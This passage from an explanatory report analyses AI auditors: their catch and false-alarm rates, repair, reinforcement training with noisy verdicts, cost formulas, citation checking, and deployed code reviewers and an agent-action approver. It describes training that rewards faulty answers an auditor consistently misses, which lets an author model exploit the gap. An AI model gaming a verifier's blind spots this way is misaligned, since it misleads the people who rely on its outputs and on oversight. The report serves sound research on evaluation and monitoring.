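Accuracy rose from 80.0% to 88.5%. The auditors flagged a third of the correct answers (505), but this did little damage because the author nearly always reached the correct answer again. Some of those flags may also have been justified, since the auditors were looking for bad reasoning, and a solution with bad reasoning can still end with the right number.

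At these rates, repair would do more harm than good if the author's error rate were below about 2.4%. Repairs were much less reliable in the example with a 20% chance of breaking correct work, but a good enough author reaches the break-even point in both cases.

Better explanations helped the author fix more wrong answers and break fewer correct ones. When the author received only the location of each suspect step, it fixed 39.2% of the flagged wrong answers and broke 5.3% of the flagged correct ones, and overall accuracy rose to 86.2%. Comments on what was wrong and how serious it was added another 2.3 points. Some comments included the corrected value, so the author did not always have to work it out itself.

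It is less clear how much of the 8.5-point gain came from the audit. The experiment had no control in which the author model tried again without feedback, and a second attempt often succeeds where the first failed. Some solutions had also hit the length limit before reaching an answer, so some of the "repairs" may just have finished them. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found a similar problem when models with up to 12 billion parameters revised their own answers. The apparent gains and losses came almost entirely from answers becoming readable or unreadable to the scoring program, rather than from better or worse reasoning. Anyone measuring r and b should count those cases separately.

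In a smaller experiment, repair made almost no difference. *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (Su and Su, 2026) used a program that checks the arithmetic in a solution exactly. A false equation isn't always a mistake, because the solution may be quoting a claim or correcting an earlier slip. A second version therefore used a model to pass on only the false equations that the solution seemed to assert. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 school mathematics problems, got 124 right, and then reviewed each answer under three conditions.

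| What the author received | Wrong answers fixed, of 76 | Correct answers broken, of 124 | Final score, of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A general request to review | 2 | 1 | 125 |
| Every false equation | 5 | 3 | 126 |
| Only asserted false equations | 1 | 0 | 125 |

Filtering the complaints prevented the damage but also most of the repairs. The same happened in three further tests with other small models and harder problems, where filtering removed 77% to 80% of the complaints. No correct answers were spoiled, but fewer wrong ones were fixed, and the final scores differed by at most one question. With so few questions, the true chance of spoiling a correct answer could still be as high as 2.9% in the largest test and 10.9% in the smallest. Fixes and spoiled answers are worth reporting separately because the final score shows only their net effect.

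Training may make the audited model better at telling good criticism from bad. *ReCrit* (2026) describes a training method that treats correcting a wrong answer and abandoning a right one as separate outcomes, although in both cases the model changes its answer after criticism.

Repair is much safer with an auditor that cannot raise a false alarm. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models had to prove whether two programs were equivalent, and a formal checker tested every step of the proof. Using the checker's error messages, the models raised the share of correct proofs from 56.4% to 79.7%, repairing a little over half of the failed proofs. Claude Opus went from 54.5% to 97.5%. The checker sends back only proofs that fail, so the second half of the formula is zero and repair cannot lower accuracy, however good the author becomes.

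### Using verdicts as a training reward

An auditor's verdicts can also be used to train the author through reinforcement learning. The author attempts a problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the auditor accepts it and 0 if the auditor flags it. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

A miss rewards faulty work, so the author learns to produce more of it, while a false alarm denies the reward to correct work, so the author learns to avoid it. If the auditor catches a fraction c of faulty work and wrongly flags a fraction f of correct work, correct work earns an average reward of 1 − f and faulty work earns 1 − c. The difference is c − f, which statisticians call Youden's index. On average, training favours correct work when the index is positive, faulty work when it is negative, and neither when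 it is zero.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 programming problems. They used tests to check whether each program was correct, then reversed some of the verdicts at random to imitate an auditor with a chosen catch rate and false-alarm rate. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first attempt.

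| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | c − f | Problems solved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 80% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 40% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results follow c − f closely. Even an auditor that rejected 70% of the correct programs helped somewhat, while one that was slightly worse than guessing left the model almost unable to program.

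According to the paper's mathematical analysis, an auditor's random mistakes only slow the learning down, and any auditor whose catch rate (c) is above its false alarm rate (f) eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one. The experiment does not settle whether this is true, because it stopped after two passes through the problems, when the models with worse auditors were still behind.

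Although both auditors had c − f of 0.3, false alarms did less harm than misses. Rad and colleagues' formula for the speed of learning offers a better explanation than the analysis they cite, which covers the late stages of training and predicts faster progress when there are no false alarms. The training method divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. When the author is usually wrong and the auditor rejects nearly everything, rewards are rare, so the few correct attempts that earn one have a large effect. On a problem that the author solves 13% of the time, the formula predicts that learning is more than twice as fast with the false alarms as with the misses. If this is the reason, the advantage should reverse once the author is usually right.

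### When the mistakes are not random

Rad and colleagues reversed verdicts at random in their experiment, but a real auditor tends to make the same mistake about the same kind of work. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of imperfect verdicts in training and concluded that whether an auditor's mistakes follow a pattern matters more than how often it makes them.

Random mistakes in the auditor's verdicts often do little harm. In one reviewed study, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark even with the verdicts on 40% of questions reversed (a c − f of 0.2). With perfect verdicts it reached 75.9%. But reversing only 30% (a c − f of 0.4) made Llama-3.1-8B's performance collapse. In another study, which limited the amount of training and penalised the author for moving far from its original behaviour, random mistakes lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on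 the model. So c − f predicts the direction of learning fairly well but is a poor guide to how much a particular author will lose.

Consistent misses are more dangerous. If the auditor always accepts one kind of faulty answer, and the author produces it even rarely, training will reward that answer every time until the author gives little else. In one controlled experiment, the author's accuracy was 0.6% after training with a miss of this kind, compared with 85.6% after training on accurate verdicts. Consistent misses that the author cannot learn to exploit do much less harm.

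The main effect of consistent false alarms during training is that the model learns from fewer of its correct answers. In one study, programs that compared answers with a key had rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form. Fixing those rejections raised the trained model's final score from 51.8% to 54.5%. A model can limit this loss by learning to write correct answers in a form the auditor accepts.

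The difference between random and consistent mistakes also determines whether the resampling ceiling applies to training. Dorner and colleagues show that if the auditor always gives the same verdict on the same answer, the best an author can do on a question, as the penalty for changing its behaviour shrinks to zero, is to answer as resampling would, so its accuracy stops at the same ceiling. Rad and colleagues' analysis has no such ceiling because their auditor's mistakes are random and average out over many attempts. Real auditors fall in between. Dong's repeated readings of the same programs often disagreed, but they also missed many of the same faults.

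A model's score can improve after training even when the verdicts it was trained on carry no information. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains largely vanished on a newer test, and other model families improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the model had already seen the older benchmark's problems. These results also weaken the evidence on noisy rewards in general, because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

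c − f can change during training because the author keeps improving. If the catch rate falls as it does on stronger authors elsewhere, c − f could start well above zero and end close to it, though nobody seems to have measured this directly for auditors that compare work with a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on the author's own work at the start and end of training, and tracking a second, trusted measure of correctness alongside the reward.

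## When is an auditor worth its cost?

An auditor can make the finished work more accurate and still cost more than it saves, because people have to read its flags and deal with the false ones. OpenAI wants its code auditor to show a finding only if the expected benefit outweighs these costs. Trębacz and colleagues calculate the value of a finding as the chance that it is right times the cost it saves, minus the cost of a person checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the damage of a false alarm.

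Let p be the chance that the finding is right, L the loss that a catch averts, h the cost of examining a flag and d the further damage of a false alarm. Then:

value of a finding = pL − h − (1 − p)d

This is above zero when:

p > (h + d) / (L + d)

Suppose examining a flag takes $20 of a programmer's time, a false alarm costs another $30 (perhaps because the programmer changes code that was fine), and the bug would cost $500 if missed. These dollar amounts, like those in the examples below, are invented. The flag is worth showing if it has at least a 9.4% chance of being right. The minimum is 1% for a $5,000 bug and 38% for a $100 bug.

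A finding is not worth showing, even if it is certainly right, when the bug would cost less than the $20 it takes to examine the flag. Trębacz and colleagues similarly note that comments on style can be correct and still have negative value. Their example is pointing out a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

The rule requires a value of p for each finding, and an auditor's stated confidence is often a poor estimate of p. A practical substitute is to measure flag precision separately for each kind of finding, such as crashes, security holes and style, and switch off any kind whose precision falls below its minimum.

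The damage from a false alarm is the hardest input to estimate. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people bypass a tool that is slow or noisy, so part of the damage is that nobody reads later flags that are correct. For this reason, OpenAI accepted a modestly lower catch rate to get fewer false alarms.

### The value of a whole auditor

The same costs determine whether to run the auditor at all. For each item it checks, it catches a fault with probability ec and raises a false alarm with probability (1 − e)f. If one audit costs k, then:

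net value per item = ecL − (ec + (1 − e)f)h − (1 − e)fd − k

The terms are the losses averted, the cost of reviewing every flag, the additional damage from false flags, and the price of the audit. The table uses the same invented costs and assumes a price of $1 per audit, a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Error rate | Losses averted | Examining flags | Damage of false alarms | Audit | Net value per item |
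| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $30.00 | $3.00 | $2.70 | $1.00 | +$23.30 |
| 5% | $15.00 | $2.50 | $2.85 | $1.00 | +$8.65 |
| 2% | $6.00 | $2.20 | $2.94 | $1.00 | −$0.14 |
| 1% | $3.00 | $2.10 | $2.97 | $1.00 | −$3.07 |
| 0.5% | $1.50 | $2.05 | $2.99 | $1.00 | −$4.54 |

As the author improves, the losses averted shrink in proportion to its error rate, while the total cost of auditing hardly changes. Setting the net value to zero gives the error rate at which the auditor breaks even:

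break-even error rate = (f(h + d) + k) / (c(L − h) + f(h + d))

Here it is 6/293, or about 2%. The next table shows which inputs matter most by starting from a 5% error rate and making one input at a time twice as bad.

| Change | Net value per item | Break-even error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $8.65 | 2.0% |
| Loss averted by a catch falls to $250 | $1.15 | 4.2% |
| Error rate falls to 2.5% | $1.33 | 2.0% |
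| Catch rate falls to 30% | $1.45 | 4.0% |
| False-alarm rate rises to 20% | $3.90 | 3.7% |
| Damage of a false alarm rises to $60 | $5.80 | 3.0% |
| Cost of examining a flag rises to $40 | $6.15 | 2.8% |
| Price of an audit rises to $2 | $7.65 | 2.4% |

The price of the audit matters least, so it can make sense to pay for a better one, such as one that uses the extra reasoning that reduced false alarms at OpenAI. In this example, an audit that cost $2 instead of $1 but raised half as many false alarms would increase the net benefit by $1.38 per item.

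When few items are faulty, the false-alarm rate matters most. With 0.5% of items faulty, the auditor would lose $3.54 per item even if its audits were free. It would need a false-alarm rate below 0.9% to break even at its current price and catch rate.

The loss that a catch averts is easy to overstate, because a catch saves money only if nothing else would have found the fault and someone then fixes it. If other checks would have found 40% of the faults anyway, and programmers ignore 30% of the true flags they examine, the loss averted per catch falls from $500 to $210. At a 5% error rate, the auditor then goes from earning $8.65 per item to losing 5 cents.

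The formula also assumes that a missed fault does no more harm than it would have without an auditor. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. If human reviewers stop looking for faults, and would have found a quarter of those the auditor misses, the added cost is $2.50 per item at a 5% error rate.

### The best threshold depends on what a flag does

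An auditor with an adjustable threshold should flag an item whenever the chance that it is faulty exceeds (h + d) / (L + d), the minimum for a single finding. The best operating point therefore depends on what happens after a flag. This table applies the bell-curve formulas to the example auditor (d′ of about 1.5), assuming a 5% error rate and a $500 loss per fault.

| What a flag does | Cost of examining it | Further damage if false | Minimum chance of a fault | Best catch rate | Best false-alarm rate |
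| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starts a quick second check | $5 | $0 | 1% | 97% | 62% |
| Interrupts a programmer | $20 | $30 | 9% | 63% | 11% |
| Stops a release | $20 | $1,000 | 68% | 5% | 0.1% |

The same auditor should flag most of the correct work in the first case and almost none of it in the last. When a flag stops a release, the auditor catches too little, even at its best threshold, to justify the $1 cost of an audit, so this use needs a more skilled auditor. The extreme rates depend heavily on the bell-curve assumption, and few real auditors can be adjusted that finely.

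The best threshold also rises as the author improves. At a 0.5% error rate, the example auditor does best with a catch rate of 11% and a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. It then earns 12 cents per item before the price of the audit, so it is worth running only if an audit costs less than 12 cents. Leaving the threshold where it was would lose $4.54 per item.

OpenAI uses different checks for training a model and for code reviews that people read. Nobody has to read the flags during training, so Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive checks there to catch as many mistakes as possible. In an experiment by Rad and colleagues, frequent false alarms reduced the benefit of training but didn't remove it, which partly supports this choice.

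A check used in training can have extra information about the task, whereas an auditor of everyday code often has to infer what the programmer intended. Trębacz and colleagues therefore train the code reviewer as a separate task. They worry that a model trained too heavily to pass one auditor's checks could learn overly cautious or stylised habits that frustrate the people who use its work.

Teams also differ in how many flags they want. They can instruct OpenAI's reviewer to report only the most critical and certain problems, as many findings as possible, or something in between, and they can put that preference in a file in their repository.

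### Checking citations

*HALLMARK* gives the catch rate, false-alarm rate and estimated price of auditors that look for false citations. The main test used 1,119 references, most of them to machine-learning papers from 2021 to 2023. The researchers created most of the false ones, for instance by giving a real paper the wrong authors. The last column below shows flag precision (the share of flagged references that are false) if 2% of all references are false, a rate *HALLMARK* treats as realistic for papers submitted to a conference.

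| Auditor | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Cost per 1,000 references | Flag precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | at least $3.30 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | $5.00 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | $3.00 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | $1.55 | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | $5.61 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | $0.25 | 3% |
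| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | about $0 | 25% |

The last row shows results for an ordinary program that looks up references in databases. The researchers developed it alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results as an upper limit and leave it out of their ranking.

The models cost about half a cent or less per reference, far less than the time spent checking their flags. In 1,000 references of which 20 are false, Sonnet 4.6 would catch 18 of the false ones and also flag 158 real ones. The audit would cost $3, but checking the flags would take nearly 15 hours at five minutes each. The program would catch 16 false references and flag 50 real ones. Using Sonnet instead would catch about two more false references but leave about 110 more flags to check.

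*HALLMARK* concludes that paying for a model makes sense in only two situations. The first is when false citations are common, as in a queue of papers already under suspicion or an author's check before submission. If 30% of the references are false, 71% of Sonnet's flags are correct. The second is when people can filter out the false alarms afterwards, which matters most when a published false citation would do serious harm.

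The second situation depends on how much time those people have. If they can read only 60 flags per 1,000 references, a random 60 of Sonnet's 176 flags would include about 6 of the 20 false references. They could read all 59 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags and find about 10, although Gemini's catch rate is only half of Sonnet's. Reading the most suspicious references first would narrow the gap, because Sonnet's false alarms tend to have lower confidence. Setting aside the least confident tenth of its verdicts cuts its false-alarm rate to 11.9%.

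The share of false references in ordinary papers may be lower than 2%. An audit of the 4,841 papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 found fabricated citations in 53 of them, or 1.1%. A paper usually has dozens of references, so the share of references that the audit found to be false must be far smaller. If 0.5% of references were false, fewer than 3% of Sonnet's flags would be right.

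Spending more on each audit didn't solve the problem. Letting GPT-5.1 search databases more than tripled the cost. If 2% of references were false, it would catch about 3 more false references per 1,000 references checked, but it would also flag about 66 more real ones. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, but every database is missing some real papers.

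A better use of the money was to have the program check every reference and send only the 237 it couldn't settle to a model. With Sonnet as the model, this caught 99.0% of the false references and flagged 3.7% of the real ones. The caveat that the researchers built the program alongside the test applies here too.

These rates can also go out of date even if nobody switches auditors. Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate on the main test was 7.2% in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, although it was nominally the same model. The researchers attribute the difference to changes in the online services that run the models. Anyone relying on a calculation like this one needs to remeasure the rates periodically.

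### Would more answers be a better buy?

The money for an auditor could instead pay for more answers from the author model to the same question. If the answers are easy to compare, like numbers or multiple-choice letters, the system can return the most common one without an auditor. Researchers call this majority vote *self-consistency*.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two at equal computing cost. In the auditing arrangement, a model wrote S answers and audited each one V times, and the system chose the answer with the best average score. If an audit takes λ times as many tokens as an answer, the total cost, measured in answers, is:

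cost = S(1 + λV)

Their main auditor was a version of Llama-3.1-8B they had trained for the job, and they allowed each audit twice as many tokens as an answer. Auditing an answer 32 times therefore takes as much compute as writing 64 more. Earlier studies had compared the methods at the same number of answers, without counting the compute used for audits. By that measure, the auditor matched the vote with a quarter as many answers. When both methods used the same total compute, the vote was better on small and medium budgets.

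| Author and auditor | Test | Compute needed to match the vote's best result | Compute needed to beat it | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

Auditing beat voting when there was a lot of compute, because voting stopped improving after about 128 answers in the main experiment. Auditing helped most on hard problems, where the right answer may be too rare to win a vote. On the hardest level of MATH, it solved up to 30% more problems than voting. On the 2024 AIME, it nearly doubled the number solved, using 256 times the compute.

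The trained auditor also needed up to 16 times less compute than an untrained one to reach the same accuracy.

Singhi and colleagues recommend that those with a large budget increase the number of answers faster than the number of audits per answer. According to their fitted curves, a budget ten times larger should allow for about 3.7 times as many answers and 2.5 times as many audits of each. In all these experiments, however, the auditor was either the model that wrote the answers or a trained version of it, which is usually the least useful kind of auditor.

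A stronger auditor can be worth far more, especially if the system calls it only when needed. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), small models answered each problem four times. If all four answers agreed, the system returned that answer without an audit. Otherwise, a stronger model compared the different answers in a single call, without seeing how many times each had been given.

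| Test | Gain over the vote with a stronger auditor | Extra compute | Change when the author audits itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +5.0 points | 44% | −3.3 points |
| MATH-500 | +5.9 points | 83% | −2.3 points |
| JEEBench (university entrance exam) | +3.5 points | 100% | −2.2 points |

Across the three tests, the stronger auditor corrected 148 wrong majority answers and changed 4 right ones to wrong. The same auditor did even better, by 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points, when it could reason freely instead of filling in an elaborate form, so the form was not the reason for its success.

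Agrawal and colleagues also calculate how strong the evidence must be before an auditor's verdict should overrule a vote. Suppose that when three answers agree and one differs, the majority is right 80% of the time and the other answer 20% of the time. The odds are 4:1 for the majority answer and 1:4 for the minority answer, so the evidence must favour the minority answer by a factor of more than 16. If an auditor with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% accepts the minority answer, that answer's odds rise by a factor of only 4.5, which is not enough. If the auditor also flags the majority answer, the odds against that answer rise by a factor of 8. If the two verdicts are treated as independent, the combined factor is 36, and the system should switch to the minority answer.

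The gains in the table are relative to a vote among four answers. On JEEBench the audit doubled the compute, so a vote among eight would be a fairer comparison there. Another alternative to auditing is to have a stronger model answer the questions itself.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) compares these options for questions about videos. When the vote was already close to the best result possible from choosing among the answers, auditing didn't help and sometimes did significant harm. When auditing added nothing to what the auditor could achieve alone, using the auditor as the author was more accurate and cheaper. An auditor was therefore worth using only when the vote had room to improve and the auditor was clearly stronger than the author and came from another family.

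Voting can also be used to withhold doubtful answers, so it competes with auditors that do the same. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that rewrites each solution as a series of small steps, has models check every step, and returns only the answers that pass. On 100 graduate-level science questions, the solving model's first answer was right 56.3% of the time. The system returned an answer in 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of those answers were right.

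The system used about 45,000 output tokens per question, enough for more than eight ordinary answers. The researchers therefore compared it with a vote among eight answers, which returned the most common answer only if enough of them agreed. The vote also answered 35% of the questions, and 82.9% of its answers were right. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −8.2 to 18.5 percentage points, so either method could be more accurate. A vote among 30 answers, which used about 1.6 times the system's total tokens, answered 41% of the questions and got 92.7% of those right.

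On easier mathematics problems, where the author model was right at least 93% of the time, the step-by-step audit raised accuracy by at most 4.8 points and left 13% to 27% of the problems unanswered. In a diagnostic run, 52 of the 88 problems that finished had failed during the rewriting step, before reaching an auditor, so the resources used on them produced no checking.

No fixed way of dividing the budget works everywhere. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) tested rules such as always using the strongest model, asking more auditors, and increasing the number of answers faster than the number of audits, as Singhi and colleagues recommend. Each rule lost at least 2.5 points of accuracy in some setting compared with the best division. Iyengar instead runs a small pilot on problems with known answers, estimates how often the author and auditor models are wrong and how far their mistakes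 overlap, and uses those estimates to choose a division. This came within 0.8 points of the best division's accuracy in every setting.

Extra audits help less when the auditing models miss the same errors. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight auditing models. A majority vote among more audits makes the accepted answers less accurate if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. Iyengar found this drop in accuracy on MATH-500 but not on the science questions.

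A majority vote is therefore the cheaper option to try first when answers are easy to compare and the author model is usually right. It doesn't work for most code or prose, because two good answers rarely match word for word.

### Can an auditor save human labels?

Sometimes the aim is to measure a model's accuracy rather than improve its work. The direct way is to have people label a random sample of its answers as right or wrong. An auditor can judge many more answers than people can, but its verdicts are biased, and correcting for that bias still requires some human labels.

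In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt calculate how many human labels an auditor can save. In the method they study, an auditor judges many answers and people label a few of the same ones. The researchers estimate the auditor's bias from the difference between its verdicts and the labels on those few, then subtract that bias from its verdicts on the rest. They average the result with the estimate from the labels alone, giving the auditor more weight the better its verdicts track the labels.

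If the auditor's verdicts are free and unlimited, and q is the share of answers it flags, the largest possible saving is:

share of labels saved = e(1 − e)(c − f)² / (q(1 − q))

The share of labels an auditor saves is the square of the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. If 20% of the answers are wrong, an auditor with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% saves 43% of the labels, so 228 are enough where 400 would otherwise be needed. If only 5% of the answers are wrong, the same auditor saves 20%.

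Dorner and colleagues prove that the saving can't exceed half if the auditor's verdicts are right no more often than the author's answers. Collecting more verdicts doesn't raise this limit. This is usually the case when the newest model is better than any available auditor. If the auditor makes half as many mistakes as the author, the limit is three quarters.

In tests on a multiple-choice exam and on ratings of chatbots, the possible saving was nearly always less than half, and often much less. The one exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The bound also doesn't apply where judging an answer is much easier than producing it.

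Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, include the cost of the audits and reach a less favorable result. Eight models judged each other's answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, giving 56 author-auditor pairs. Auditing would need fewer human labels than direct sampling for only six of those pairs, and for no pairs on MMMU-Pro, which adds images.

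For the six of 56 pairs that save labels, the researchers calculated how much a human label must cost before the auditor saves money. At October 2026 prices, the break-even costs were about $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55 per label. If a label costs $5, five of these six pairs would be cheaper than direct sampling. The 50 pairs that save no labels would not save money at any label price.

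Of these, GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a far weaker model, needed the fewest labels. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it as an auditor would have taken four times as many labels as having no auditor. GPT-5.5 was right about 80% of the time, so an auditor that accepted every answer would have been right about 80% of the time too.

Even the six successes are overstated, because the calculation leaves out the cost of finding the known wrong answers needed to measure a catch rate.

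Part of the poor result comes from the method, though. Choi and colleagues use the labels only to measure the auditor's catch rate and false-alarm rate, then estimate the author's accuracy from the auditor's verdicts. By their formula, the auditor with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would need 31% more labels than direct sampling when the author's error rate is 20%, and four times as many when it is 5%. The method that Dorner and colleagues analyse saves labels in both cases, because it also uses the labelled answers as direct evidence of the author's accuracy. With enough labels to set the weights well, it should do no worse than direct sampling.

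Choi and colleagues also found a way to reduce the number of labels needed without using an auditor. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by its stated confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample of the same size. Grouping therefore gives the same precision with roughly a fifth fewer labels, at almost no extra cost. The method works even though the model's confidence is badly calibrated, because the groups only need to differ in how often their answers are right. Sampling equal numbers from every group was much worse, with a typical error of 4.56 points, because most of the answers were in a few large groups.

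## What has happened where AI auditors are in daily use?

A company that runs an auditor every day can easily count the auditor's flags and see what people do with them. It rarely knows how many faults the auditor missed, because nobody checks most of the work it accepted. The published figures are therefore mostly about flags, and few are catch rates or false-alarm rates. They come mainly from auditors that review code changes or decide whether a programming agent may carry out an action.

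### Code review at OpenAI and Anthropic

In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues reported on OpenAI's code reviewer, which can read the whole repository and run code. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, the company's programming agent. Of those comments, 46% led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. More than 80% of the reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive.

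The 36% is a flag rate, so it doesn't show how much of Codex's work was faulty. If the reviewer caught 70% of faulty pull requests and flagged 10% of correct ones, the formula for working back from flags implies that 43% were faulty. With the same catch rate, if it flagged 30% of correct ones, 15% were faulty. OpenAI has not published the reviewer's catch rate or false alarm rate for everyday reviews.

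The gap between 46% and 53% is also hard to interpret. The reviewer may make more mistakes about Codex's code, or people may be less willing to improve code they didn't write. OpenAI concludes that the reviewer is about as effective on Codex's code as on people's, but bugs that Codex and the reviewer both overlook produce no comments, so they don't affect either percentage.

Anthropic's Code Review, launched in March 2026, has several agents look for bugs in parallel and checks their findings before posting them. Anthropic reports that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Reviews took about 20 minutes on average and generally cost $15 to $25. The share of pull requests that got substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Among pull requests that changed more than 1,000 lines, 84% got findings, with an average of 7.5 each. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code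 Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic launched a beta of Claude Ship, another set of agents that review pull requests.

Neither "led to a change" nor "marked incorrect" measures a catch rate, because both count only the comments the reviewer made. Suppose 100 pull requests each contain a serious bug, and the reviewer correctly flags the bug in ten of them. The programmers might fix all ten and mark no comments incorrect, even though the reviewer missed 90% of the bugs.

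These figures are not reliable measures of flag precision either. A programmer may ignore a correct comment, or make a needless change because that is quicker than arguing. Engineers mark a finding as incorrect only if they read it, decide it is wrong and bother to say so, so ignored findings lower the reviewer's apparent error rate.

Even a careful reader can misjudge a comment. In a talk in November 2025, Trębacz described several cases of dismissing a comment on familiar code, then finding after an hour's work that the comment was right. Experienced engineers hired by OpenAI to grade comments also found it hard to judge code they didn't maintain.

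Anthropic's reviewer is expensive for routine changes. If 5% of pull requests contain a serious bug and the reviewer catches 70% of them, then at $20 per review each bug caught costs about $570, not counting the time people spend reading comments. That is a low price for catching one bug Anthropic describes, a one-line change that would have broken logins to a live service, but most bugs do less harm. InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* reports that some developers doubted whether the price and the wait were practical for teams with many pull requests. The best auditor in Yang and colleagues' test, a single agent, cost $2.97 and took about ten minutes per pull request.

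Telling an AI reviewer what the team already knows may be an easy way to improve it. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, gives an example from OpenAI's repository. One rule forbids renaming a certain notification, even though the code labels it experimental, because another product listens for the old name. The reviewer couldn't learn that from the changed lines. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer found 98% of the required rule violations with such rules and 58.3% without them. The tests also included harmless changes, but Srikanth gives no false-alarm rate for them and warns that broad rules easily create noise.

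Missing knowledge of this kind also helps explain why the auditors in Yang and colleagues' study did worse on one company's private code than on open-source projects. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the company's code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and this difference accounted for about a fifth of the drop.

### What developers do with the comments

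*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers who don't sell AI reviewers, collected 54,713 comments that three of these tools had left in public projects. Developers had marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

"Resolved" only means that someone closed the discussion, which they can do without changing any code. A comment can also be right and stay open. The researchers read 470 open discussions in which a developer had replied:

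| Developer's reply | Discussions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the comment | 114 | 24% |
| Said the code was that way on purpose | 112 | 24% |
| Said the comment was incorrect | 67 | 14% |
| Other replies, such as putting it off or asking for more discussion | 177 | 38% |

So about a quarter of these "unresolved" comments had succeeded. The many replies about intentional choices fit the earlier finding that auditors raise false alarms when they don't know what the work is supposed to do. But only 1,056 of the 15,652 open comments had any reply, and the rest may be quite different.

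*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) used a stricter measure and found a much lower figure. In 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents, a significantly lower rate than for suggestions from people. The two studies covered different projects, but much of the gap between 16.6% and 72.9% probably arises because the other study counted closed discussions. A developer can close a discussion after fixing the problem in a different way or deciding that there was no problem.

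The most useful evidence would be a change in the number of bugs that reach users. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer pull requests at OpenAI have needed a later bug fix, but they give no figures. A blog post summarising *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a medium-sized software company that doubled its output, as it had planned. Automated review overtook human review and the load on each reviewer roughly doubled, but the share of changes that the company later reversed held steady. The steady share is mildly encouraging, although a company reverses only the faulty changes that someone notices.

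### Approving an agent's actions

An auditor that checks an agent's actions must decide on each action it reviews before the agent takes it, so its mistakes have immediate effects. Codex normally works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands but has no internet access. To do anything outside the sandbox, it must ask the user for approval. With Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a separate model answers these requests instead of the user.

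*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI to illustrate the effect of an AI auditor. Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox, and the other 720 went to the auditor, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without the auditor, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

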